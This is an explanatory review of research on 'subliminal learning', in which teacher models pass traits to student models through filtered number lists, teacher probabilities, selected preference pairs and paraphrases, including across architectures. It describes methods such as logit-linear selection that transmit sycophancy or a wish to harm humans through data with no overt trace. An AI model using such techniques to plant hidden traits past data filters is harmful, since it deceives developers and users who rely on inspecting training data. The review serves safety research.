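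## Have traits passed between models with different initializations?

Traits have passed between language models with different initializations, at least when the models were small. Tang and colleagues found that number lists can pass on a teacher's preference for an animal to students with different initial weights, pretraining data and architecture. But only a minority of these students clearly acquired the preference, and it usually increased much less than in students that shared the teacher's base model. The few tests with larger models have found weak transfer or none.

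### How the number-list tests worked

The main models were Pythia-160M, with 160 million weights, and OLMo-1B, with about a billion. Both have variants that differ from them in known ways. Some variants of Pythia-160M share its initialization but not its data order, while others differ in both. The OLMo-1B models vary in their random seed and pretraining text.

Because base models complete text instead of answering questions, Tang and colleagues made each teacher by fine-tuning a base model on 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with the same animal. Students were trained on 10,000 of the teacher's filtered number lists, and matched control models were trained on lists from the teacher's base model. A student's gain is the probability it gives the animal on 50 new sentence openings, minus the probability its control gives.

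For most pairs of base models, Tang and colleagues made ten teachers with different training settings. They trained students on each teacher's numbers under 30 to 56 further combinations of settings, with one control for each combination. An average could hide an effect that appears only under some settings, so they counted the students whose probability for the animal was higher than that of every control for the same pair of base models.

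If the numbers carried no preference, a student would beat the highest of 56 controls about once in 57 attempts. For a more exact benchmark, the researchers repeated the count 20,000 times, each time choosing at random which run under each combination of settings to treat as the control.

### Transfer through number lists

The table shows the share of students above every control, the share that chance would exceed only 5% of the time, and the median gain among the students above every control.

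| Teacher's and student's base models | Above every control | Chance limit | Median gain of those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 4% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 2% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
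| Same model | 86% | 6% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different text collection | 37% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Different initialization, same text collection | 48% | 6% | 3.4 |
| Different initialization and text collection | 37% | 5% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 4% | 2.5 |

In every row, the observed count was higher than in any of the 20,000 random repetitions. Transfer also occurred in both directions between Pythia and OLMo, so it requires neither a shared initialization nor a shared architecture. But only 12 of the 15 pairings of different OLMo models showed a significant effect when tested separately. In the other three, the teacher was pretrained on the Dolma collection.

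The medians in the last column cover only the students that beat every control. They leave out 81% of the Pythia students whose initialization and data order both differed from the teacher's, and 86% of the students in the tests between Pythia and OLMo, so the typical student in these groups gained less than the medians show. In a side experiment, Tang and colleagues trained 336 students on numbers from the six dog-loving teachers that had transferred best from Pythia-160M to one version with different initial weights. The median gain over all 336 was 0.09 percentage points and the mean was 0.5, so a few successful students accounted for most of the effect.

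The medians also combine animals with different results. For Pythia students that differed from the teacher in both initialization and data order, the median gain above every control was 5.6 points for dogs but only 0.4 for pigs. The largest single gain among these students was 61 points. A small gain can still be large relative to the starting probability, which was only about 0.1% to 1.2% for the tested animals in the untrained Pythia models.

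One weakness of these controls is that the teachers wrote shorter lists than the base models. Fine-tuning had made the teachers stop early, so the typical dog-preferring teacher wrote about two numbers per list, while the base model usually wrote all ten. Training on shorter lists might by itself change which animals a student prefers. Tang and colleagues checked this in the cases where transfer between different models was large enough to measure. The probability of "dog" rose by three to four percentage points on average, and no other animal they checked gained more than 0.1 points. A general effect of short lists would probably have raised several animals at once.

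### What the models need to share

Traits transfer far more strongly between models that share the whole base model than between models that share only the random starting weights. For the dog preference in Pythia, the average gain was 45 points higher with the same base model than with a different initialization and data order. A shared initialization alone gave a much smaller advantage in Pythia and no detectable advantage in OLMo. Using the same order of pretraining data didn't strengthen transfer between Pythia models of the same size.

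Tang and colleagues also pretrained Pythia-160M again with the original initial weights and data order, but on different hardware. Small numerical differences built up during pretraining and left the new model with different weights from the original. Transfer between the two was only about as strong as between models pretrained on the data in different orders.

This agrees with the theorem of Cloud and colleagues, which requires the two models to have a shared starting point. For a pretrained model, that starting point is its weights at the end of pretraining, so the theorem doesn't cover two models that share only their random initial weights.

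### Transfer through the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues also tested soft labels with a different kind of teacher. They fine-tuned each teacher on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love a certain animal, such as the bear. They then had the student write continuations of ordinary documents, filtered out those that mentioned an animal, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the rest.

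The controls were stricter than in the number-list tests. Each control learned from a placebo teacher that had the same base model and was also fine-tuned, but on documents with a neutral detail, such as a lighthouse, in place of the animal.

When the teacher and student were both versions of Pythia-160M, every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did. The tests for bears and lions covered all 100 teacher-student pairings of ten models. Unlike in the number-list results, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

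The researchers then tried 30 pairs of different models. Most paired Pythia models of different sizes, and the rest paired Pythia with AMD's version of OLMo or an older Qwen model with a newer one. In 26 pairs, the students' average gain was at least two points and clearly above zero. In the other four, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion weights. In 13 pairs, the student gained more than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. A stronger preference in the teacher can't fully explain this, because in five of those 13 pairs the teacher built on a different model had a weaker preference than the one built on the student's base model.

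These results are less informative about hidden signals than those from the number lists. The student's training text never names a bear, but the teacher's probabilities include a value for the word "bear" at every position, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the loss. The filter may also have missed some hints. A larger language model found references to the target animal in 0.29% of the continuations that passed the filter, compared with 0.09% for the controls. The experiment does show that a developer can remove every mention of an animal from the training text and still pass on a preference for it to an unrelated student.

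### Good teachers and good students

The amount of transfer between two base models can change considerably when the teacher and student swap roles. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed its preference to larger Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights about as well as to itself, but acquired little from any of them. With number lists, three versions of Pythia-160M with different initial weights all passed the dog preference more strongly to the original than to one another. Among the OLMo models, the one pretrained on the C4 collection was a comparatively strong teacher, and the one pretrained on Dolma was a comparatively strong student.

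The asymmetry also occurs between models of the same size and architecture, so differences in size or architecture do not fully explain it. The asymmetry was much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs, and the strongest teachers and students varied with the animal. In the number-list tests between Pythia and OLMo, the average gain did not differ significantly between the two directions.

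Tang and colleagues used checkpoints from different points in pretraining to see how the two abilities develop. They first built teacher and student from the same checkpoint. With checkpoints from the first half of Pythia-160M's 143,000 pretraining steps, the number lists transferred little of the teachers' animal preference, even though that preference was already near-perfect after fine-tuning. Transfer rose sharply at later checkpoints, but when it rose varied between versions of the model.

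The researchers then combined 13 checkpoints in every possible way, using each one as the base for teachers and for students. Strong transfer needed a late checkpoint on both sides. The two abilities did not grow together, though. The checkpoint at step 85,000, for instance, was more effective as a teacher than as a student. A simple formula described most of the results:

transfer from t to s ≈ a_t × b_s + c × exp(−|t − s| / L)

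Here a_t measures how well checkpoint t transmits a preference, and b_s measures how well checkpoint s acquires one. The last term adds a bonus for checkpoints that are close together in pretraining. c sets the size of the bonus, and L sets how quickly it fades as they get further apart. In 13 such grids of Pythia checkpoints, the formula explained 90% to 97% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. It also worked well for three of four OLMo models.

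Suppose that checkpoint A has a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, while checkpoint B has a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. Without the bonus for closeness, the formula predicts these amounts of transfer:

| | Student from A | Student from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher from A** | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| **Teacher from B** | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A is the better teacher of the two. Its numbers have a large effect on students from B but little effect on its own students, so someone who tested A only with its own students might wrongly conclude that its numbers carry no preference.

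With soft labels, both abilities appeared much earlier. Teachers built on the checkpoint at step 2,000 could already pass a preference to later students, but students from that checkpoint acquired almost nothing, even from later teachers whose preference was stronger. This happened in all 33 grids the researchers tested, most of which paired different models. They caution that the soft labels may not have caused the earlier onset, since the teachers and the training text also differed.

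Most of the number-list grids compare checkpoints of a single model, so they don't prove that the asymmetry between separate models has the same cause. But they make failed experiments harder to interpret. When a trait doesn't pass between two models, the teacher may be one that transmits poorly to any student, or the student one that learns poorly from any teacher. Ministral hardly responded to number lists from its own teachers, but it might still teach another model effectively.

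### Limits of the Pythia and OLMo tests

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards and was not trained as an assistant. The traits were preferences for animals, with a smaller study of trees and colours. Tang and colleagues note that transfer could differ in strength and mechanism for larger models or other kinds of trait. Pythia and OLMo also have similar tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so they split most number lists in much the same way. Traits might transfer less between models that split numbers differently.

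The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training, which damaged the students' general ability to predict text. With the same base model, the average gain usually peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the number lists. Between different models, it was still rising when the experiment ended after 20 passes. Damage alone can't explain the preference, because the controls deteriorated similarly without acquiring it. Tang and colleagues also detected transfer after much shorter training, which barely affected general ability in OLMo. Still, a developer who stops training before a student deteriorates should expect smaller effects than the largest in the Pythia experiments.

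Another difficulty was that some of the public models were mislabelled. Three versions of Pythia-160M were supposed to differ from the original only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues compared the saved checkpoints and found that all three had the original's initial weights after the first step of pretraining. The match was still visible in the final models. A few rows of weights belong to tokens that never occur in the data, so training only shrinks those rows. In all three models, they pointed in almost exactly the same direction as in the original's initial weights.

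The researchers therefore pretrained two models with new initial weights, and used them for the Pythia results that change the initialization but keep the same data order. The results that change both use public models whose initial weights do differ. Any other study that used the three mislabelled models to test a change of initialization would have compared models with the same initial weights.

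### Tests with larger models

Number lists have also carried a preference between larger models from different families, though only weakly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Qwen2.5-7B teacher told to love cats wrote a million number lists. A Llama-3.1-8B student trained on them named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80% of their answers, depending on the settings. Each setting was run only once, but a smaller test with 200,000 lists and two runs per student showed the same gap.

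The evidence for transfer to Llama would be stronger with a matched control, since the test compared the trained model only with the untrained one. Cats are a common answer, and training on any number lists might make that answer a few points more frequent. Tang and colleagues' results make real transfer plausible, but this test alone can't establish it.

Too little data may explain why earlier experiments mostly failed. In the same work, more unique lists strengthened transfer between copies of one model, and some students acquired almost nothing from 10,000 lists but a strong preference from 500,000. An effect that is still only a few percent after a million lists could easily have been undetectable with 10,000.

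In 2026, Simon Schrodi and colleagues reported some transfer of traits through number lists between Gemma and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues describe these results as a few modest cases that Schrodi's team did not follow up systematically.

However, an experiment with steering vectors suggests that traits do not pass easily between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, adding a trait's steering vector to an OLMo model made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with that trait. If training on those numbers pushed OLMo towards the trait, one would expect the vector to improve its predictions. This may be why transfer between families is weak, but the experiment tested only one pair of models and does not rule out transfer by another route.

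In small digit classifiers, transfer succeeded when the models shared starting weights and failed when they did not. This rule did not hold in Madl's larger-scale tests.

### The Nemotron test

The clearest negative result comes from *Beyond Owls*, where the trait was skill at counting how often a letter occurs in a string of words. The teacher, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion weights, was fine-tuned on this task. It then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, after a filter had removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. The training data was ordinary prose, unlike in the number-list experiments.

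| Model | Accuracy before training | Control | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, same base model as the teacher | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, different base model | 9.8% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

With a different LoRA configuration for both teacher and student, the Qwen student reached 59.8%. The Nemotron student did no better than its control or the untrained model, although Nemotron could learn to count letters when trained directly.

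This result rules out an effect on Nemotron nearly as large as the one on Qwen, but there could still be a small effect. With 3,300 questions, the sampling error of the difference between student and control is roughly 0.7 percentage points, so a real gain of one point could have gone unnoticed. Many of the gains that Tang and colleagues found between different models were about one point.

The two students also started from different skill levels. Each number from 0 to 10 was the correct answer equally often, so always giving the same number would be right 9.1% of the time. Nemotron's initial accuracy was hardly better than this, while Qwen could already count letters to some extent. The same work suggests that ordinary text from a teacher is much better at strengthening an existing skill than at creating a new one. In another of its experiments, the student initially couldn't predict the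 outputs of a small random network at all. It did not learn to do so from the teacher's sampled text, even though both had the same base model. Nemotron may have failed because it started with almost no skill at counting letters, and not because its base model differed from the teacher's.

A more informative test would train a Nemotron student on text from a Nemotron teacher that had learned to count letters. If that student improved, the failure with Qwen's text would be good evidence that the skill depends on a shared base model. If it didn't, Nemotron would be a poor subject for the experiment.

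### The choice of traits

Researchers tend to study traits that they expect to transfer. Cloud and colleagues chose animals that the original model already tended to favour. Tang and colleagues did much the same. They started with 98 animals, kept the 46 whose names are single tokens, and ranked those by the probability that the untrained models gave them. "Dog" was always first or second. They chose the animals for the Pythia tests from the top 15 because they wanted to strengthen preferences that every base model could already express.

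Choosing traits in this way can make transfer look more common than it is. It doesn't create false evidence of transfer, because the matched controls would show the same rise if something other than the teacher's preference caused it. The choice might also favour transfer between different models especially. If both models already tend to complete "My favorite animal is the" with "dog", a weak signal may be enough to strengthen that tendency. A trait that is unusual for the student could be harder to pass on.

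Transfer also depends on the choice of model. In *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), a teacher told, for example, "You love owls" passed on its preference to a meaningful degree in only one of four models tested, even though teacher and student shared a base model. Transfer also failed when the instruction contained a more complex idea, such as that AI is superior to humans. Continuing only with the model and traits that worked will give clearer results, but the results won't be representative.

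Some traits may seem unable to transfer only because the training settings don't suit them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer of preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and adding a steering vector also failed to produce these preferences. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, however, preferences for rabbits and frogs did transfer with the smallest possible LoRA matrices and a carefully chosen learning rate. So did a preference for kangaroos, which Cloud and colleagues had been unable to pass on with the same Qwen model. A preference for leopards still didn't transfer reliably. The preferences that did transfer did so only within a narrow range of settings, so an experiment with one standard set of settings would probably have missed them.

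Testing for only one trait can also hide transfer or make it appear where there is none. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on text from a teacher with one trait changes a student's preferences for many others. Students sometimes came to prefer something similar but not identical to the teacher's favourite. They also changed broadly early in training, before more specific preferences emerged. If a student of another architecture comes to favour wolves after training on text from a teacher that prefers dogs, a test for dogs alone will miss the transfer. If the student's probabilities for many animals rise at once, the same test may count this as transfer even though it has little to do with the teacher's particular preference. Measuring many traits in every student, including traits that no teacher had, would reveal both errors.

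## Does ordinary prose carry traits across architectures better than number lists?

Prose probably does carry traits between architectures better than number lists, although the main experiments differ in their traits, models and training methods. The best evidence comes from ordinary preference data, where one model selected the training examples and students of other architectures acquired the trait it had selected for. Between copies of a single model, prose seems to carry traits less well than number lists. Prose may work better between different models because its meaning contains faint hints of the trait, which any model that understands English could pick up.

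### A theory of weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how text on unrelated subjects could carry a trait without depending on one model's weights. They treat a language model as a source of whole responses. The probability of a response r depends on the user's prompt p and on a system prompt s, a standing instruction such as "You really love owls". Their central hypothesis is that

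log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that depends only on the user's prompt and the response. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Such a formula would always work if the lists could be any length, but the hypothesis is that fairly short lists are enough. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describes a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every combination of prompt and response. The table would be enormous, but lists of about 10,000 numbers reproduce most of its structure. An untrained network lacks this structure, which develops during pretraining. Shetty also reports that the relations between rows are consistent across language models, even when the responses are random strings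 of tokens.

According to the formula, an instruction changes the log-probability of a response by

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ v · ψ(p, r), where v = φ(s) − φ(no instruction)

Most responses have nothing to do with owls, but v · ψ is rarely exactly zero. If a developer trains a model on many responses for which v · ψ is slightly positive, the small effects add up. They shift the model in the direction v, and it behaves as if it had received the instruction.

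The theory needs a further assumption to cover other architectures. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) assume that ψ hardly changes during fine-tuning and is roughly the same in different models. Examples that increase one model's preference for owls should then do the same in another model. Strictly speaking, the instruction must also shift both models in similar directions, because each model has its own φ.

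The theory also covers number lists. A teacher told to love owls will, on average, write lists for which v · ψ is positive. If ψ were fully shared, these lists would influence every model, but they have mostly had weak effects on students from other families, so the sharing must be incomplete, at least for numbers. The steering-vector test of ten traits in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* supports the same conclusion. ψ may be shared more for prose than for lists of arbitrary numbers, since models have all learned from similar prose, but the theory doesn't establish this.

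### How to score a preference pair

Aden-Ali and colleagues used the theory to design a method called logit-linear selection. It works on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers use such data to make assistants more helpful, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

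Logit-linear selection doesn't change any of the text. A teacher model scores every pair, and the student trains on the pairs with the highest scores. With r⁺ for the preferred answer and r⁻ for the rejected one, the score is

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket is the teacher's margin in favour of the preferred answer when it has the instruction, and the second is its margin without the instruction. Suppose the prompt asks how to fix a dripping tap, and the teacher gives the two answers these invented log-probabilities:

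| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the owl instruction | −42.0 | −40.5 | −1.5 |
| With the owl instruction | −43.1 | −42.4 | −0.7 |

The score is −0.7 − (−1.5) = 0.8, which is possible even if neither answer mentions an owl. The instruction makes both answers less probable, but the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor, so the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one rise by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2.

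DPO trains the student to increase this same margin above its starting value, but without the instruction. On every pair with a positive score, the instruction increases the teacher's margin. A student can therefore fit the selected data by behaving as if it had the instruction.

A rough calculation shows how much selection matters. Suppose the scores of 740,000 pairs are normally distributed around zero. The highest 25,000 would average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero and total roughly 55,000 standard deviations. In a random 25,000, positive and negative scores would nearly cancel, and the total would typically be within about 160 standard deviations of zero.

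Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on data with only one answer per prompt. Such datasets are often less diverse, and their examples tend to push the model towards some other behaviour. In a preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer removes much of what the two answers share.

### Students of other architectures

Aden-Ali and colleagues selected data for several behaviours, including preferring an animal, replying in a foreign language and acting as an evil ruler. All the examples selected for the language test were in English. According to Syla and Li, Aden-Ali's team also removed examples directly related to the target behaviour and tested the students without the system prompt. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that a selected subset kept its effect on models with different architectures.

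In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts replicated the method with traits of more practical concern. Their teacher, OLMo-2-1B, has about a billion weights. They gave it a system prompt describing either extreme sycophancy or a wish to harm humans, and had it score 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset. For each trait, they kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores.

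They then trained five students on each selection. One was a copy of the teacher, and the other four were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Rnj-1. Hu and colleagues call these four unrelated to the teacher, although OLMo-3 and the teacher come from the same developer. They trained the controls the same way on 25,000 random pairs from the same pool.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the student 500 factual questions in which the user tentatively suggested an answer. The score was the student's accuracy when the suggestion was right minus its accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. To measure misalignment, they asked the student 35 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was both misaligned and coherent.

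Training on the selected pairs increased the target trait compared with both the original model and the control, including in the unrelated students. This is stronger evidence for transfer between architectures than the Llama student's slight preference for cats after training on number lists, because that test had no matched control. But the two experiments also used different training methods, so the advantage could come from contrasting two answers, or from choosing the most useful 3% of the data, rather than from the prose itself.

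The dataset and the training settings also matter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that logit-linear selection made students more sycophantic with Tulu 2.5, but not meaningfully so with delta learning data. In DPO, the parameter β controls how strongly the student is held to its original behaviour. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, where teacher and student were the same OLMo model, one selection of pairs barely produced a preference for owls when β was 0.02. The effect was stronger at 0.16 than at 0.04. Hu and colleagues used 0.08, twice the value in the original experiments.

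Ordinary prose doesn't always carry a trait to another model. In *Beyond Owls*, it failed to improve Nemotron's letter counting, possibly because Nemotron had little skill to begin with. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* repeated the experiment with a Qwen2.5-7B teacher and students, and the students improved over their controls even though the original Qwen model answered only 10% of the questions correctly, about the same as Nemotron. A low starting score therefore doesn't rule out transfer, although Qwen may have had some ability that the test didn't register.

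### Paraphrases that preserve the meaning

In most prose experiments, the teacher generates the content, so the content may reflect its trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instead gave the teacher sentences to paraphrase. Their experiment tests whether wording can carry a preference. It doesn't test whether the preference can transfer to another architecture, because the teacher and student shared a base model, GPT-4.1 nano.

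Gisler and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. They told the teacher to love a certain animal and to write several faithful paraphrases of each sentence. GPT-4o mini scored how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those scoring 0.95 or lower. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and a matched control trained on paraphrases from the same model without the instruction to love the animal.

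In a second test, the original sentences insulted the animal. A teacher that loved dolphins had to paraphrase statements such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The table shows how much more often the student named the animal as its favourite than the control did, in percentage points:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
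| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

Mentions of dolphins in the training data can't explain the result by themselves. The control also trained on insults to dolphins, yet it named dolphins in 34.4% of its answers, not significantly more than the original model's 31.8%.

Within the same model family, number lists seem to carry traits more strongly than prose. Gisler and colleagues cite a 48-point rise for owls through number lists in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, while their own paraphrases had no significant effect for owls. They suggest that their effects may be smaller because they used only 1,000 different sentences. If prose has an advantage, it is probably that models of other architectures can use more of what it carries, not that it carries more of the trait.

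In the experiment, Claude supplied the content and another model paraphrased it, and the student acquired a preference that only the paraphrasing model had. Paraphrasing text to remove one model's style can therefore introduce another model's trait.

### Is it only faint meaning?

Tang and colleagues point out that prose can convey a richer range of meaning than number lists. A sycophantic teacher might favour slightly more agreeable answers, none flattering enough for a filter to catch. Any student that understands English could learn from this tendency. Transfer between architectures would then be ordinary learning from very weak hints, and would provide little evidence about whether a model-specific fingerprint can carry a trait.

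The replication by Hu and colleagues is open to this objection. They shortened every answer to its first 20 tokens before scoring, and a model is most likely to agree, praise or refuse at the start of an answer. Selecting for sycophancy could simply have favoured pairs in which the preferred answer opens more warmly. The teacher also wrote none of the text, so it could have passed on the trait only through its choice of pairs, not through its own habits of wording.

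Another of their results suggests that different models can interpret the signal. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that makes a model fit the selected data as well as possible. It first optimises a list of vectors in place of the prompt, then has the model put the list into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. A second language model reads the resulting prompt and predicts which behaviours the data would teach. For sycophancy, it identified the trait every time from all three prompts that OLMo-3 produced. With Qwen's prompts, it did so nine times out of ten for one and never for the other two. Prompts from random pairs almost never revealed either trait. So an unrelated model could sometimes describe in English what the selected pairs had in common, as we would expect if the signal lay partly in the meaning of the text.

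Tang and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Draganov and colleagues, in which preferences also passed between model families through filtered prose that a teacher wrote itself. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in that text. In a small test, a stricter filter roughly halved the transfer in some students.

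Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases are the hardest case for the objection because their meaning was nearly fixed. A second judge and manual inspection found that only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases of insults to dolphins softened or reversed the insult. But both judges looked at one sentence at a time, and a shift too small to notice in one sentence could still add up over 10,000 of them, as weak correlations do in the log-linear theory. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning, and no human systematically checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

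Different models could also share signals that mean nothing to a reader. Number lists carried preferences between Pythia and OLMo, although a list of numbers has no obvious meaning, and prose could carry such signals too. An experiment would therefore have to determine both whether the signal depends on the models being related and whether it depends on meaning.

To test for kinship, researchers could build teachers and students on two base models, A and B, and try all four combinations. Let T_AB be the gain of a student built on B from a teacher built on A, relative to its matched control. The useful quantity is

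K = (T_AA × T_BB) / (T_AB × T_BA)

If each gain is just the teacher's strength multiplied by the student's susceptibility, these factors cancel in K, which equals 1. Suppose A's text raises the trait by 20 points in A's student and 10 in B's, while B's text raises it by 8 in A's student and 4 in B's. K is then (20 × 4) / (10 × 8) = 1. A's student gains five times as much from its own teacher as B's does, but only because A is a better teacher and a better student. If the two gains across models were 1 and 2 points instead of 10 and 8, K would be 40, and kinship would matter a great deal. The ratio is only useful when all four gains are clearly above zero.

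To test for meaning, researchers could have an unrelated model without the trait rewrite both the teacher's text and the control's. This would preserve most of the meaning while changing much of the wording. They could also show readers large batches of text from the teacher and the control, and ask which batch came from the model with the trait. The possible explanations predict different results:

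| Test | Faint meaning | Meaningless pattern shared by models | Signal specific to one base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship ratio K | About 1 | About 1 | Well above 1 |
| Neutral rewriting | Transfer mostly survives | Transfer falls sharply | Transfer falls sharply |
| Readers compare batches | Better than chance | Chance | Chance |

Neither test for meaning is perfect. A paraphrase can preserve some of the original style, so part of a meaningless pattern might remain. Readers might also miss a hint that a student can learn from. A useful next step would be to train students from several model families on Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases and on number lists from the same teachers. This would compare prose with numbers directly while keeping the meaning of the prose almost constant.

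## By what mechanism could a trait reach a different architecture?

A trait seems to reach a different architecture most easily through words related to it. Separately trained language models arrange their vocabularies in similar ways, so a student that learns to favour the related words also learns to favour the trait. This works when the training signal includes such words, as a teacher's full probabilities do. Filtered number lists contain none, and the mechanisms proposed to explain how they carry traits depend mostly on details of one particular model.

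### A direction inside the model

At each token, a language model holds its internal state as a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a list of the same length. Adding it to the state shifts the model's behaviour in a consistent way, for example towards favouring cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues argue that a teacher told to love cats behaves much as if someone had added such a vector, and that a student trained on number sequences the teacher writes learns nearly the same vector.

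They compute both vectors from the internal state h at the marker that opens the model's answer, averaged over many number prompts:

v_teacher = average of [h(original model, cat instruction) − h(original model, neutral instruction)]

v_student = average of [h(trained student, neutral instruction) − h(original model, neutral instruction)]

The first vector measures how the instruction changes the model, and the second measures how training changed the student. The student's shift became steadily more similar to v_teacher during training. In controls trained on ordinary number lists, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1.

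Similar directions could be a side effect of training, so Blank and colleagues also removed and added each vector:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add v_student to the original model | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Reset the trained student's state along v_student to its original value | More than half of the acquired trait disappears |
| Remove v_teacher while the instructed teacher writes its lists | The student acquires almost nothing |
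| Add v_teacher to a teacher that has no instruction | The student acquires the trait |

The vector is therefore a large part of the mechanism in these models, but not all of it. In Qwen, adding v_student didn't fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing the vector didn't eliminate the preference entirely.

The lists can also transmit directions with no recognisable meaning. When the researchers steered a teacher with a random vector, its student still learned that vector but showed no new trait. This may also explain why preferences for some animals never transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could produce in Qwen were mostly the ones that number lists could pass on (rank correlation 0.75). However, Tang and colleagues could no longer detect this relation in Pythia after accounting for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

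### Testing the direction on another model

A vector from one model can't simply be added to a model of another width. If a trait passes between them, the student must have a direction of its own that changes the probabilities of numbers in a similar way. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. For each of ten traits, they extracted a vector from both models, then measured whether a model's own vector helped it predict text that the other had written with the trait:

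relative improvement = (loss without the vector − loss with it) / loss without the vector

Vectors worked best on text from the model they came from. OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's number lists worse. But when two OLMo models shared a base, each model's vectors improved its predictions of the other's lists.

A worse prediction doesn't prove that the lists push OLMo away from the trait. Suppose that both models make the same predictions before steering. Let s_A be the change that the trait makes to each token's score in the teacher, and s_B the change that the vector makes in the student. For small changes,

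improvement in loss ≈ Cov(s_A, s_B) − ½ Var(s_B)

where the covariance and variance run over tokens, weighted by their probability. If the two changes are equally large and have correlation r, the improvement is proportional to r − ½. With a correlation of 0.3, adding the full vector raises the loss, although adding half of it would lower the loss. Training on the lists would then still move the student slightly towards the trait. The test therefore rules out close agreement between Qwen and OLMo, but leaves room for the weak transfer found elsewhere.

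The vectors may also have been poor detectors. OLMo's vectors had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary answers, even though those answers expressed the traits openly. A good vector for loving cats should help OLMo predict an answer that praises cats.

Blank and colleagues also trained students on the other model's lists. The table shows how often each student named the animal, with the untrained model's rate in brackets:

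| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teacher, Qwen student | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
| Qwen teacher, OLMo student | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

They conclude that transfer does not occur. Any transfer was certainly not large, but the untrained model is a poor baseline here. Four of the six rates fell, by 40% to 69%, probably because training on any number lists makes these answers less common. Matched controls could have shown whether the cat and dog lists still had a small effect.

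Transfer between sizes of Qwen2.5 was just as hard to detect. A 7-billion-weight teacher raised the rate for cats by 65.7 percentage points in a student of the same size. In students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion weights, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Sharing a developer and model family was therefore not enough for strong transfer through a standard set of 10,000 lists.

### Meaningless connections in the weights

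If a preference for cats changes a model's choice of numbers, the link could be meaningful, such as a fondness for the number nine because cats are said to have nine lives. It could also be an accident of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tried to separate these possibilities by adding random noise to a model before using it as both teacher and student:

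W_new = W + σ × (standard deviation of W) × random numbers

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, and the random numbers have mean 0 and variance 1. They set σ to 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, the most noise each model could take and still follow instructions. For Llama, they also had to leave the attention weights unchanged.

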